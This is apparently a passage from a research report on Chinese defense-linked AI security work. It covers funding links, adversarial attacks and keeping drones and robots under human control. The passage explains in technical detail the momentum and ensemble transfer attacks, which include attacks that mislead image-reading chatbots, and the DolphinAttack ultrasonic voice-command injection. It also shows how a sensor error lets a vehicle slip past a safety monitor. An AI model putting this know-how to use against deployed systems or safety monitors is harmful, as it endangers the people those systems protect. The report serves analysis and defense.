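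The benchmark evaluates the agent's perception, planning and execution because, as *AGENTSAFE* argues, looking mainly at the final outcome hides important failures. For example, two household robots might be told to put a metal can in the microwave and switch it on. One recognizes the danger and refuses. The other agrees and makes a workable plan, but drops the can. The microwave is safe in both cases, but the second robot may succeed once its grip improves. The gibberish from DeepSeek-VL2 was misleading in the same way, because it made an incompetent model look cautious.

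*RoboSafe* (2025) presents a defensive guardrail that checks a robot's behavior while the robot is running. The researchers tested it in a simulated home with three kinds of agent built on GPT-4o. One alternates between reasoning and acting, another writes its plan as computer code, and the last reviews its past mistakes before trying again. The researchers compared their guardrail with three existing ones and also measured how well the robots still performed ordinary tasks, because a guardrail that blocked every action would prevent all accidents but make the robot useless.

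A military robot would need different rules, because soldiers may legitimately order it to do things a household robot should always refuse. A military version could reuse the method of checking each stage, but it would need a different list of hazardous instructions.

### Who paid?

Neither the March 2021 version of *Dual Attention Suppression* nor the 2025 version of *AGENTSAFE* names a funder. Someone presumably paid for the researchers' time and computers, so this omission is not evidence for or against defense funding.

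The leaders of the two groups have disclosed more about their support. Liu's lecture lists an award for young scientists from the National Natural Science Foundation of China and selection for the Beijing Nova Program, a municipal scheme for young researchers. Wei lists six grants as principal investigator: three from the foundation, two from the China Postdoctoral Science Foundation and one from a national talent program. All these sources are civilian, though a classified project could not appear on such a list.

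Wei's talent-program grant, which runs from 2025 to 2027, funds research on recognizing objects in a "complex and adversarial environment". The phrase could apply to a self-driving car in heavy traffic or a missile searching for a camouflaged target.

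## How are Tsinghua, Zhejiang and other civilian universities involved?

Among the civilian universities that study AI security, Tsinghua University in Beijing probably has the clearest public link to military funding. In 2018 one of its vice presidents wrote that a team known for its work on fooling AI models also had a military project worth more than 100 million yuan. No known document shows that the project funded the work on fooling AI models. There is less evidence about Zhejiang University, and most of it concerns where China's hackers studied.

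### Tsinghua's commission from the military

Tsinghua's vice president, You Zheng, published an article on military-civil fusion in AI in June 2018. According to a passage quoted in the Washington Examiner's *This university wants to use AI to boost China’s military* (2024), the CMC's Science and Technology Commission had entrusted Tsinghua with building a "high-end military intelligence laboratory", where "intelligence" means artificial intelligence. You Zheng argued that military AI and general AI share the same basic theory and core technology, so the laboratory would also help China's civilian AI.

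Kania translated another part of the article for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, as *Tsinghua's Approach to Military-Civil Fusion in Artificial Intelligence* (2018). This part names two existing laboratories: the State Key Laboratory of Intelligent Technology and Systems, which dates from 1990, and an education-ministry laboratory for intelligent microsystems. The article describes both as bases for AI research in general, and neither laboratory's name refers to the military.

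Next, You singled out the team of Zhang Bo, a senior computer scientist. The team had taken on a project on AI theory and key technologies for "human-machine cooperative operations" (the Chinese word for "operations" means combat). The CMC Commission's special zone for defense innovation funded the project with more than 100 million yuan (about $15 million). In the same passage, You credited the team with advances in attacking and defending deep-learning models and named one of its members, Zhu Jun.

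This is rare public evidence of whom the special zone funds and how much it pays. The project was worth at least five times the highest spending cap in the 2022 list of pre-research topics, and about a third as much as all the PLA research contracts with published values in 2023 and 2024 combined.

The article should count as good evidence that the project existed, because a vice president is unlikely to have invented a project and attributed it to a named military body. However, You was promoting the university and had reason to make its military work sound important. The article also gives no grant number and does not describe what the team delivered.

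Little has emerged about the military intelligence laboratory since then. The Washington Examiner repeated You's statement six years later without reporting who ran the laboratory or whether it had opened. Kania's *In Military-Civil Fusion, China is Learning Lessons from the United States* (2019) again mentions the CMC's support for Tsinghua's research on human-machine operations, probably based on the same evidence.

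Tsinghua has other defense laboratories. According to an ASPI article republished by the Indian news site ThePrint, it has at least eight, one of which works on air-to-air missiles. In June 2017, the university and the Chinese Academy of Engineering held a conference on military-civil fusion and AI. China Brief's *Civil-Military Fusion and the PLA’s Pursuit of Dominance in Emerging Technologies* reports that the audience included a senior official from the CMC's Equipment Development Department.

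You's later paper with Fang, Li and colleagues (2020), *Research on Innovation Path of Artificial Intelligence Technology Based on Comparative Analysis*, connected defense and robustness more directly. They noted that AI was already widely used in the economy and national defense but still needed to become more flexible, explainable, robust and secure. They proposed that the military would first adopt civilian results, the two sides would then innovate together, and military demand would eventually lead civilian demand. The English version lists one address as Tsinghua's "Lab for High Technology" and names a study of military-civil fusion in Guangdong as its funding source. It is unclear whether this laboratory is related to the one the CMC commissioned.

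### How the momentum attack works

Zhu's group is well known for an attack that works on models the attacker has never seen. It appeared in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017). Six of the seven authors worked at Tsinghua, and the seventh worked at Intel Labs China, part of the American chipmaker.

The attack improves on the fast gradient sign method, whose single large step can miss because models are only roughly linear. An attacker can instead take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. This small-step version nearly always fools the attacker's own copy, but it transfers poorly because it tends to exploit quirks that other models don't share.

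Dong and colleagues kept the small steps and gave the attack a memory. At each step, the attacker updates a running total of the gradients, g, and then moves the input x in the direction of that total:

g_new = μ · g_old + ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₁

x_new = x_old + (e / T) · sign(g_new)

T is the number of steps, and μ sets how much of the old total the attacker keeps. The attacker divides each gradient by ‖∇ₓL‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, so that one very large gradient can't outweigh the others. If μ is 0, the attack is the same as the ordinary many-step attack.

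Suppose an input has two features, the budget is 0.3, and the attacker takes three steps of 0.1. After division, the gradients at the three steps are (0.6, 0.4), (0.7, −0.3) and (0.6, 0.4). For simplicity, assume they are the same with and without memory. The ordinary attack follows the sign of each gradient, so it raises the first feature at every step but raises, lowers and then raises the second, for a total change of (0.3, 0.1).

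With μ at 1, the running totals are (0.6, 0.4), (1.3, 0.1) and (1.9, 0.5). All the entries are positive, so the attacker raises both features at every step, for a total change of (0.3, 0.3). Momentum keeps the brief reversal at the second step from changing the attack's direction. If that reversal was a quirk of the attacker's copy, the new result is more likely to work on another model.

In one experiment, Dong and colleagues built attacks on an image classifier called Inception v3 and tried them on other models. The table shows how often each attack succeeded:

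| Model under attack | One step | Many steps | Many steps with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, the attacker's own copy | 72.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Inception v4 | 28.2% | 22.8% | 48.8% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 26.2% | 19.9% | 48.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 25.3% | 16.2% | 35.6% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 with adversarial training | 4.8% | 4.1% | 7.8% |

Momentum roughly doubled the many-step attack's success rate on the unfamiliar models, but adversarial training still stopped most attacks. The best attack built on a single model fooled an adversarially trained model 26.1% of the time.

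To do better, the group attacked several models at once, on the reasoning that an input that fools all of them is more likely to fool one more. The attacker averages the models' raw scores (called logits) before computing the loss:

l(x) = w₁l₁(x) + w₂l₂(x) + … + w_K l_K(x)

Each l is one model's scores, and the weights w add up to 1. Averaging the raw scores worked better in the group's tests than averaging the models' probabilities or losses.

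A two-model example suggests why. One model gives "vehicle" a score of 4, which corresponds to a probability of 98%, and the other gives it 0, or 50%. A small change to the image lowers the first score to 3, which still corresponds to 95%. The average probability therefore barely moves, from 74% to 73%, while the average score falls from 2 to 1.5, which corresponds to a drop from 88% to 82%. The attacker can see progress against a very confident model more easily in the average score than in the average probability.

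Dong and colleagues report that this version also fooled adversarially trained models that the attacker could not inspect. The voting systems designed in Zhengzhou would have to withstand this kind of attack.

The method won first place in two attack contests at NIPS 2017, a leading machine-learning conference. In one, attackers had to cause any wrong answer, and in the other, a specific wrong answer. Researchers still build on it. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) improves on the original attack, which it uses as a baseline along with seven other momentum-based attacks.

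### From attacks to testing

The group works on defenses as well as attacks. *Adversarial Attacks and Robustness Evaluation in Deep Learning* (Dong, 2021), a doctoral thesis that Zhu supervised, also develops a new form of adversarial training and a benchmark for comparing attacks and defenses.

The benchmark uses robustness curves, which show how a model performs as the attack gets stronger. Accuracy at a single attack strength can mislead. Suppose model A keeps 60% accuracy under a weak attack and 10% under a strong one, while model B keeps 50% and 40%. A developer who tests only the weak attack will choose A, although B is much safer against a strong one.

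The thesis also covers an attack on face recognition in which the attacker can see only the system's final decision, such as "match" or "no match". The attacker starts with an image that already produces the wrong decision and makes it look more and more like the intended face, keeping only the changes that leave the decision wrong. This normally takes a great many attempts, but Dong reduced the number by learning from earlier attempts which directions of change were promising and by searching over fewer dimensions. The tests included a commercial face-recognition system.

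The group has since moved on to language models. In 2023 Dong, Zhu and others altered pictures to fool openly available models and then gave them to commercial chatbots. Google's Bard described the altered pictures wrongly 22% of the time and Baidu's ERNIE Bot 86% of the time. The experiment showed that transfer attacks also work on chatbots that accept images, though both products are long out of date. The group has also done work closer to alignment than the momentum attack, testing such models for truthfulness, privacy and fairness, and experimenting with training models to reason about safety before they answer.

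### Does a document connect the group to defense work?

You's article does connect the group to a military project, saying that Zhu was on the team that had the CMC money and that the team won all three titles in an international competition convened by Google. This is almost certainly the NIPS 2017 competition, which Google researchers organized. The momentum attack won two of the competition's three contests, and another entry from the same Tsinghua group won the third, for defenses. Zhang also sat on the committee that examined Dong's thesis.

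The article does not say that the military project paid for the attack. The project's title describes people and machines fighting together, which might involve robustness, but the title doesn't mention it. Large university teams also usually have several sources of funding. The momentum paper's Tsinghua affiliations are the computer science department, a brain and intelligence laboratory and a national research center for information science. None of these is the military intelligence laboratory, and no known document places Zhu's group there or in Tsinghua's other defense laboratories.

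The CMC may therefore have funded the attack, or it may have funded people already good at this kind of research. In the second case, the military would still have gained access to their expertise.

### Zhejiang University and the sensor

Researchers at Zhejiang University, in Hangzhou, are known for attacks that exploit the physics of sensors. In 2017 a group led by Wenyuan Xu published DolphinAttack, an attack that uses inaudible ultrasound to send commands to voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa.

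The attacker uses a spoken command to vary the strength of an ultrasonic tone. An ideal microphone would produce a signal exactly proportional to the sound, s, but a real one adds a small part that depends on its square:

output = A · s + B · s²

A 25 kHz tone whose strength rises and falls 1,000 times a second contains frequencies of 24, 25 and 26 kHz, all above the range of human hearing. Squaring the signal creates new frequencies at the differences between them, including 1 kHz, which is well within the range of speech. The microphone therefore records a sound that was never audible in the room. The same thing happens to each of the many frequencies in a real command.

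In this attack, the speech-recognition model correctly transcribes the signal it receives, so adversarial training would do little to help. A better defense is a microphone that filters out ultrasound, or software that detects the traces the squaring leaves.

In 2021 the group used sound to interfere with cameras. Many cameras have motion sensors that help steady the picture, and sound at the right frequency can make these sensors register movement that isn't happening. The camera then corrects for the false movement and blurs the image, which can cause an object detector to miss a car or detect one that isn't there.

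A military might want to do this to an enemy's drone, but distance is a serious obstacle because DolphinAttack worked only within about two meters.

The university also studies how to attack models themselves. The Record's *Chinese universities connected to known APTs are conducting AI/ML cybersecurity research* describes work there on data poisoning and on planting backdoors during training.

Zhejiang University hosts several state key laboratories, including one for industrial control and one for blockchain and data security. The central government backs these laboratories, but that doesn't mean their funding is military. No known public document ties the university's research on sensors or backdoors to a defense or state-security grant. The Academy of Military Sciences' survey of physical attacks does have a link to the university, since its first author also lists a Zhejiang University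 address.

Zhejiang Lab, also in Hangzhou, is separate from Zhejiang University. The provincial government, the university and Alibaba founded it in 2017, and some researchers have posts at both the lab and the university. The similar names make it easy to credit one with the other's papers or funding.

### Peng Cheng Laboratory and Shanghai Jiao Tong University

The Guangdong and Shenzhen governments set up Peng Cheng Laboratory, a research institution in Shenzhen, in 2018. Its large computing system has helped Huawei and Baidu train language models. According to *Peng Cheng Lab (鹏城实验室)* by MERICS, a German think tank on China, the laboratory also has one of the country's most advanced cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practicing attack and defense. MERICS reports that the PLA is believed to use the range to rehearse offensive operations, but does not explain the basis for this.

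Fang Binxing, the engineer behind the range, helped create China's internet censorship system. He has called for using AI to make cyberattacks more adaptable, secret, effective and robust. "Robust" here describes an attack that keeps working as defenses change, which is almost the reverse of its meaning in research on protecting AI. The range could be used to test AI models under attack, but there is no public evidence that it has been.

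Shanghai Jiao Tong University, like Tsinghua, has won AI-related PLA contracts. In July 2017 it was also one of nine institutions that agreed to cooperate on research and talent with the Strategic Support Force, then the PLA branch responsible for space, electronic and cyber warfare, according to a China Brief report based on state media. The PLA dissolved the force in 2024, and it is unclear what became of the agreement.

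### Six universities with ties to hackers

Shanghai Jiao Tong and Zhejiang are two of the six universities in *Academics, AI, and APTs*, a 2021 study by Dakota Cary for CSET. An APT, or "advanced persistent threat", is a skilled and usually state-backed hacking group. Cary started from universities with past ties to such groups and then looked at their research on AI and computer security. This table draws mainly on the account in The Record:

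| University | Tie to hackers or the security services | AI research found |
|---|---|---|
| Hainan | A professor worked with APT40, a group linked to the Ministry of State Security | Early warning of attacks that flood a network with traffic |
| Southeast | A professor helped run a 2014 hacking contest that gave points for breaking into real American targets | Spotting unusual network behavior |
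| Shanghai Jiao Tong | Staff published papers with members of APT1, a PLA hacking unit | Mostly intrusion detection, with some work on finding software flaws and guessing passwords |
| Xidian | A joint graduate program with a state-security body that managed APT3 | Finding, exploiting and repairing software flaws |
| Zhejiang | Many military hackers were recruited there | Attacking and defending AI models |
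| Harbin Institute of Technology | APT1 recruited there | Almost entirely medical |

Harbin is one of the Seven Sons, and the other five are civilian universities.

The ties vary widely in strength. Anyone can check the joint papers and the joint degree. The evidence about Hainan came from Intrusion Truth, an anonymous group that exposes Chinese hackers, although American prosecutors later made a similar allegation about a university there. Zhejiang University's tie is weaker because nobody has connected the university itself to a particular hacking operation, and graduates of a good computer-security school find work in many places, including the army.

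The study's other evidence about Zhejiang is more suggestive. The university taught students to attack and defend AI systems and offered classes on writing intelligence reports, a skill that Cary points out has little use outside national security. But different students may have taken the two courses, and an intelligence course doesn't show that the security services funded AI research.

Most of the research CSET studied used AI to protect ordinary computer networks. CSET found programs on attacking and defending AI systems themselves at only two of the six universities. Zhejiang University, where this work was a focus, was not among the universities with the strongest ties to hackers. Shanghai Jiao Tong had much closer ties but worked mostly on network security.

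The Southeast professor received funding from three secretive programs for information-security research. A paper by a Xidian author acknowledged a state laboratory's fund for "unclassified projects", which suggests that the laboratory also had classified ones. Neither case involved research on fooling AI models.

Published papers alone can't show how much research Harbin does on AI and computer security. Only two of its 51 papers on AI dealt with computer security. Cary suspects that the university was doing more such work without publishing it, partly because it has clearance for top-secret projects. That may be right, but there would also be few papers if the university did little such research.

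The study predates AI agents that can break into networks by themselves, so its account of how AI helps hackers is out of date. Its evidence of past ties between universities and hacking groups is still useful.

### How strong is each link?

A buyer's own record of a contract is stronger evidence than a university's account of its projects, which is in turn stronger than an inference from who works or studied where. This table ranks the main links in that order, from strongest to weakest:

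| Link | Type of evidence | Connection to attacks on AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua's and Shanghai Jiao Tong's PLA contracts | Award notices from the buyers | Possible in one or two cases, judging by the titles |
| The CMC project at Tsinghua | A vice president's article, which names the funder and the amount | The same team studied such attacks |
| Shanghai Jiao Tong's agreement with the Strategic Support Force | State media report | None known |
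| Xidian's joint program with a state-security body | Public degree program | Mostly about software flaws |
| PLA use of Peng Cheng's cyber range | A belief that MERICS reports | None known |
| Zhejiang University and military hackers | Recruitment and courses | The university does this research, but the link to it is an inference |
| CMC money for the momentum attack | Inference from overlapping people | Direct, if the inference is right |

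The best-documented links are the least relevant to attacks on AI models. The evidence is weakest for the most relevant link, but it would be stronger if one of the Tsinghua group's papers on adversarial attacks acknowledged the special zone.

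## How do researchers try to keep unmanned systems under human control?

Research on controllable autonomy has a clearer link to the Chinese military than most work on fooling AI models, because several of the papers come from NUDT, the PLA's own university. These researchers treat control mainly as an engineering problem. They consider a machine under control if it avoids collisions, stays within set limits and carries out its orders. They pay much less attention to stopping it on command, and none of their methods includes a rule from the laws of war.

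### Reliability, obedience and law

Suppose an army sends a drone to search a valley for enemy trucks. The drone is reliable if it doesn't fly into a hillside, and obedient if it turns back when its operator recalls it. Neither quality makes its use lawful, because a drone with both will still attack a farmer's truck if someone orders it to.

The NUDT papers are mostly about reliability. One paper on drone swarms also covers how an operator gives orders. Academy of Military Sciences and defense-company papers on these methods are hard to find, so the NUDT papers may not be typical.

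Legal rules are harder to turn into software than a rule such as staying one meter from an obstacle. According to HCSS (2025), a think tank in The Hague, human control already has an implicit basis in international law, because someone has to be accountable for the use of force. The law's proportionality rule also forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. There is no accepted formula for "excessive", so a commander has to make that judgment, and needs time and accurate information to do so.

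### Putting limits on what a machine learns

In reinforcement learning, a program tries many actions and learns which ones earn the most reward. In *Lightweight Safe Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End UAV Navigation*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated drone to fly through a forest. The drone earned 100 points for reaching its goal and lost 50 for a collision, and it also received smaller rewards and penalties. The study has no known defense connection, but it clearly shows the standard method.

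A drone trained only on rewards can learn to take bad risks. Counting only the two main rewards, 100 points for reaching the goal and −50 for crashing, a program that reaches the goal on 70% of flights and crashes on the other 30% would average 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 50 = 55 points. A program that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise hovers until time runs out would average 50, so training would favor the one that crashes.

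Constrained reinforcement learning therefore keeps a separate account of danger:

maximize J_R(π), subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here π is the program's way of choosing actions, J_R is its expected reward, J_C is its expected cost, and d is the most cost the designer will accept. In the forest study, the cost counts collisions and adds a smaller penalty for flying too close to an obstacle. Training combines the two accounts into one score:

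J_R(π) − λ · (J_C(π) − d)

The multiplier λ sets the penalty for exceeding the limit. The training software raises λ while the cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. Suppose the cost is the chance of a crash, and the limit is 10%. With λ at 10, the bold program scores 55 − 10 × 0.2 = 53 and the cautious one scores 50 + 10 × 0.1 = 51. With λ at 20, the scores are 51 and 52, so training shifts toward the cautious program.

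The limit applies to the average, which is a serious weakness. A drone that crashes on 1% of its flights may satisfy its designer, but if 100 such drones each fly once, independently, the chance of at least one crash is about 63%.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Time-Varying State and Control Constraints*, took a different approach. Four of the six authors worked at NUDT, one at Central South University in China and one at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. Their program steers with a command that has three parts:

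u = v + ρ · ∇B(v) + K · ∇B(x)

The learned command is v. The other two parts act like springs. One keeps the controls within their limits, and the other pushes the vehicle away from obstacles, based on its position and motion, x. Through ρ and K, the program also learns how strong the springs should be. B is a "barrier", a penalty that rises steeply near a limit. In its simplest form it is −log(m), where m is the remaining margin. The slope is 1 at 1 meter from the limit, 10 at 10 centimeters and 100 at 1 centimeter, so the push gets stronger as the margin shrinks. The real method caps the slope very close to the limit.

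The program can also look several steps ahead and correct its course before it gets into trouble. The group compared it with three standard constrained-learning programs in a simulator, first with obstacles in random places and then with obstacles directly between the vehicle and its target:

| Program | Random obstacles: collided | Random obstacles: reached target | Path blocked: collided | Path blocked: reached target |
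|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 10% | 90% | 81.5% | 18.5% |
| TRPO-L | 9.5% | 90.5% | 83.5% | 16.5% |
| PPO-L | 9.5% | 90.5% | 80% | 20% |
| NUDT, without looking ahead | About 3% | About 97% | 23% | 77% |
| NUDT, looking ahead | 0% | 94.5% | 0% | 59.5% |

When the path was blocked, looking ahead made the NUDT program safer but less likely to reach the target. The full program never crashed, but it failed to reach the target in 40.5% of its runs.

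The comparison slightly favors the NUDT program, which started with an approximate mathematical model of how the vehicle moves, while the others had to learn from trial and error alone. The NUDT group's safety proof holds only under certain conditions, including that the vehicle's initial, untrained way of driving is already safe for several steps ahead.

The researchers then tried the method on a small wheeled robot, which overtook a slower one, and on a full-size HongQi electric car. Both vehicles received the obstacles' positions instead of having to detect them. The slower robot measured its own position with satellite and inertial sensors and sent it over Wi-Fi, which an enemy vehicle would not do, and the car's software received the obstacles' locations in advance.

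### Checking a network before it flies

Researchers use formal verification to try to prove that a neural network won't give a forbidden answer for any input in a certain range. Testing can't prove this because there are too many possible inputs to try.

The difficulty comes from the network's basic units. A common type, the ReLU, passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. If some inputs in the range make that number positive and others make it negative, the checker has to consider both cases. Thirty such units can produce more than a billion combinations.

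Most fast checkers simplify the problem by calculating a range of outputs that is somewhat too large. Suppose a drone must never turn faster than 10 degrees per second, and the checker calculates that its network's outputs lie between 2 and 12. This result doesn't show whether the network can break the rule, because its true maximum might be 11 or only 9.

*UR4NNV* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), written by six researchers at NUDT and two at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, takes the opposite approach. It calculates a range of answers that the network can definitely produce. The software follows one randomly chosen set of cases at a time. If it finds that the network can produce answers from 5 to 11, it has proved that the network breaks the rule. If it finds only 3 to 8, it tries another set.

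If the software reaches its maximum number of attempts without finding a violation, it checks a sample of inputs and reports that the rule holds with a level of "confidence". The confidence is roughly the share of sampled inputs whose answers fall within the area the software has already explored. If 970 of 1,000 do, the confidence is 97%.

The 97% figure measures how much of the network's behavior the software has covered. A commander could easily misread it as the chance that the drone is safe, but an attacker would look for inputs in the part the software missed. The researchers recommend the method mainly for finding faults. They tested it on ACAS Xu, a standard set of small networks for drone collision avoidance, and reported that it was more effective and efficient than existing methods.

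### A simple backup, and a distance it needs to know

Engineers can also design around main software that they will never fully verify. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a design that pairs an advanced but untrusted controller with a simple, safe one. A monitor watches the vehicle and switches to the safe controller when danger is near. In Auto GCAS, a system that prevents aircraft from hitting the ground, the backup is a preset maneuver in which the aircraft rolls and then pulls up. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) uses Auto GCAS as an example and also describes an alternative, in which the vehicle keeps calculating safe paths and can fall back on the latest one at any time.

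The monitor has to act early enough. Consider a drone flying toward a wall at 20 meters per second. The monitor and brakes take half a second to respond, and the drone can then slow down by 4 meters per second every second. It needs this much room:

distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking)

= 20 × 0.5 + 400 / 8 = 10 + 50 = 60 meters

If the monitor switches to braking at 60 meters or earlier, the drone stops in time.

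If the drone's sensor overestimates distance by 15 meters, it reads 75 when the wall is 60 meters away, so the monitor leaves the clever controller in charge. The monitor acts when the sensor reads 60, but by then the wall is 45 meters away. The drone covers 10 of those meters during the delay and has 35 left for braking, so it hits the wall at about 11 meters per second (√(400 − 2 × 4 × 35)), even though the monitor, the switch and the brakes all worked as designed.

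If the engineers know the error never exceeds 15 meters, they can set the monitor to act at 75 meters. The drone will then brake earlier than it usually needs to, and may not fly through narrow gaps. Slowing down also helps, because at 10 meters per second the same drone needs only 17.5 meters to stop.

An enemy can cause larger errors than the engineers allowed for. If a painted pattern stops a camera from detecting a truck, the monitor may receive no distance measurement. Robustness therefore matters for control as well as security. A second sensor of a different kind, such as a laser rangefinder, would help.

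No known Chinese defense-linked study uses a monitor that switches to a separately verified backup controller. The closest work at the Seven Sons is probably RoboSafe, the guardrail for household robots. NUDT's swarm software gives collision avoidance priority over the mission, which is simpler than switching controllers.

### Handing over to a person

A machine can also hand a decision to its operator when its output is uncertain, for example when several trained copies of its program give different results. Beijing Jiaotong University's PLA contract for an uncertainty-analysis module may have involved something similar, but no published Chinese defense-linked study of such a handover is known.

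Some work on the underlying problem is civilian. *Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) acknowledges funding from the National Natural Science Foundation of China and Beijing's municipal science commission. One of the foundation grants has a joint-fund number, so another body may have contributed.

Handing control to a person takes time. If the drone in the earlier example alerts an operator who needs five seconds to understand the situation, it will travel 100 meters before anyone takes control. A handover therefore makes more sense for slower decisions, such as whether a truck is military, than for avoiding a wall.

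Human control also depends on the operator trusting the machine about as much as its reliability warrants. If a machine's alerts are right 70% of the time, an operator who accepts all of them probably trusts it too much, and one who rejects most of them probably trusts it too little. An interface could show the first operator more evidence against the alerts and the second operator the machine's record of correct alerts.

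To do this, the interface first has to detect the problem. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Eye-Tracking Characteristics*, tried to detect it from eye movements. Their participants watched a simulated map of aircraft and weapons and decided whether to accept automated alerts. The system's planned reliability was 50%, 70%, 80% or 90%, and each person made 30 decisions at each level. After every six decisions, participants answered questions about how much they trusted the system.

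The researchers report that their model could detect from people's eye movements when they trusted the system too much or too little. But they analyzed only 10 people, and told them in advance how reliable the system would be, which an officer in a war would seldom know. All four researchers worked at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, a civilian university.

A related study, *Trust in machines* (Zhu, Hua and colleagues, 2025), does have a military co-author, from NUDT. Its other authors are from Nanjing Audit University. The researchers measured people's trust during a simulated drone surveillance mission, on an ordinary computer and in virtual reality. In both settings, personality affected how much people trusted the machine before using it, and this initial trust helped predict their trust during the mission. This is a difficulty for an army that relies on officers to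 catch a machine's mistakes, because their trust may depend partly on temperament.

Both groups measured trust without testing an interface that adjusts it. No Chinese defense-linked study of such an interface has come to light.

### One operator and 21 aircraft

A swarm makes human control harder because one person has to oversee many machines. The most detailed Chinese military example is *Mission Oriented Miniature Fixed-wing UAV Swarms* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2019), whose nine authors all worked at NUDT. They flew 21 small aircraft in three groups, each with two leaders and five followers, and also tested target recognition and tracking.

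Each aircraft in this system observes its surroundings and decides how to carry out its task. The aircraft negotiate to divide tasks among themselves, so the swarm needs no central controller. The operator gives general commands, such as searching for targets, tracking them or getting into formation. The researchers chose this arrangement partly because flying each aircraft through an ordinary control station would overwhelm the operator.

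A rough calculation supports them. If each of the 21 aircraft sends the operator one question every two minutes, and each question takes 15 seconds to answer, the operator has 315 seconds of work to do every 120 seconds. One person could keep up with only eight aircraft.

American researchers have reached a similar conclusion. *GURU* (2026) describes a DARPA program in which one commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, including in trials without communications or satellite navigation. In another DARPA program, researchers considered teams of up to 250 robots. In such systems, the person sets goals and limits, handles exceptions and authorizes important actions instead of piloting.

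The NUDT swarm has one radio channel for commands and coordination and another for images and video. Each aircraft also has a separate manual control link in case of an accident. A pilot could use this link to save one aircraft but couldn't fly all 21 by hand, and an enemy may be able to jam every channel at once.

The designer must therefore decide in advance what an aircraft does when it loses contact. If it returns to base, the enemy can defeat the whole swarm with a jammer. If it continues the mission, jamming won't stop it, but a commander who learns that the target is a school can't call it off. A compromise is to let it continue scouting but forbid it to attack without new permission. The army gives up some military advantage this way, and the approach works only if the aircraft can distinguish a real order from a forged one.

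These aircraft also can't stop in midair. The NUDT team's fixed-wing model cruises at 19 meters per second and would fall if it flew too slowly. The paper's turning formula gives it a turning radius of about 64 meters when it banks at 30 degrees. An aircraft ordered to halt therefore has to circle or land, and neither is entirely safe over a battlefield.

### Stopping the machine or finishing the mission?

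In these papers, control mostly means completing the mission without breaking anything. In the NUDT vehicle study, for example, two conventional controllers used for comparison stayed behind a slower vehicle in some tests, and Zhang, Peng and colleagues counted this as a failure. Staying behind was safe, and a person overseeing the vehicle might have preferred it.

The same researchers accepted a large loss of performance for safety, since their full program would miss its target to avoid a crash. But the program's own rules kept it from getting too close to an obstacle, and no person intervened.

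Liu, Wang and colleagues come closer to human control in the ordinary sense, because their operator can give new commands or take over an aircraft. They say the manual link is meant to protect the aircraft in an accident. Their main experiments test whether the swarm can fly in formation, track targets and launch quickly. To test human control, they could have ordered all 21 aircraft to break off, measured how long each took to respond, and repeated the test while jamming the radio.

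None of this is unique to China or to armies. Engineers usually want a vehicle to need rescuing as rarely as possible, and a drone that avoids obstacles on its own is safer for everyone nearby. But better autonomy can also make people less able to intervene, because it lets an army send more machines farther away with fewer operators.

### China's position on human control

Chinese officials publicly support human control of weapons. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden, then the US president, agreed that humans should retain control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. In June 2026 China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting in Geneva that weapons should remain under human control, as AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports.

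In *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People’s Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, Stokes (2024) told a US congressional commission that China's policy on lethal autonomous weapons was ambiguous enough to let it build them if the technology matured. At the time, he saw no sign that any of the PLA's lethal weapons had meaningful AI-enabled autonomy. He also expected China's leaders to be slow to let AI make strategic decisions, because they insist on tight political control, especially of nuclear weapons.

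In October 2025, the Taipei Times published a Reuters review of Chinese patents, tenders and research papers. Reuters found that Beihang University had filed a patent for using DeepSeek's AI to improve a drone swarm's decisions when it targets "low, slow, small" threats, a military term for drones and light aircraft. Two dozen other tenders and patents described efforts to make drones recognize and track targets and fly in formation with little human intervention. Reuters could not establish whether all the products had been built.

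This work doesn't necessarily contradict the official position. A swarm can find and follow a target by itself and still wait for a person's permission to fire. Defending against small drones leaves little time for a person to decide, which gives any army a reason to automate. However, under the public statements, an official could still describe a weapon as under human control even if a person only switched it on and approved a general mission.

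Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai wants China and the United States to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control" so that they can't use the term for very different levels of autonomy. Jiang and Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, published their proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* in September 2026. Jiang also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents and a ban on AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. Sisson argued that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure.

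Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals when AsiaOne reported on them later that month. Some experts doubt that a hotline would help, since Chinese officials didn't answer American calls during the 2023 spy-balloon incident. The proposed limits on nuclear and cyber operations would not cover most drone swarms. A shared definition of human control could affect them, but only if it specified what a person must be able to do after launch, such as call the aircraft back.

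## What do grant acknowledgments reveal, and what do they hide?

A grant acknowledgment links money to a particular paper more directly than any other public record, but a missing acknowledgment proves very little. In a sample of 18 recent Chinese-funded papers on AI security, no listed funder is a defense program. Much of this research may well be purely civilian. But authors can leave funders out, some grants have a second sponsor that the paper doesn't name, and the searches that produced the sample could easily have missed defense grants.

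### Reading a funding line

*Temporal-frequency-phase feature classification using 3D-convolutional neural networks for motor imagery and movement*, a paper on classifying brain signals with a neural network, acknowledges grant JCKY2021413B005 from the "National Defense Basic Scientific Research Program of China (Defense Industrial Technology Development Program)".

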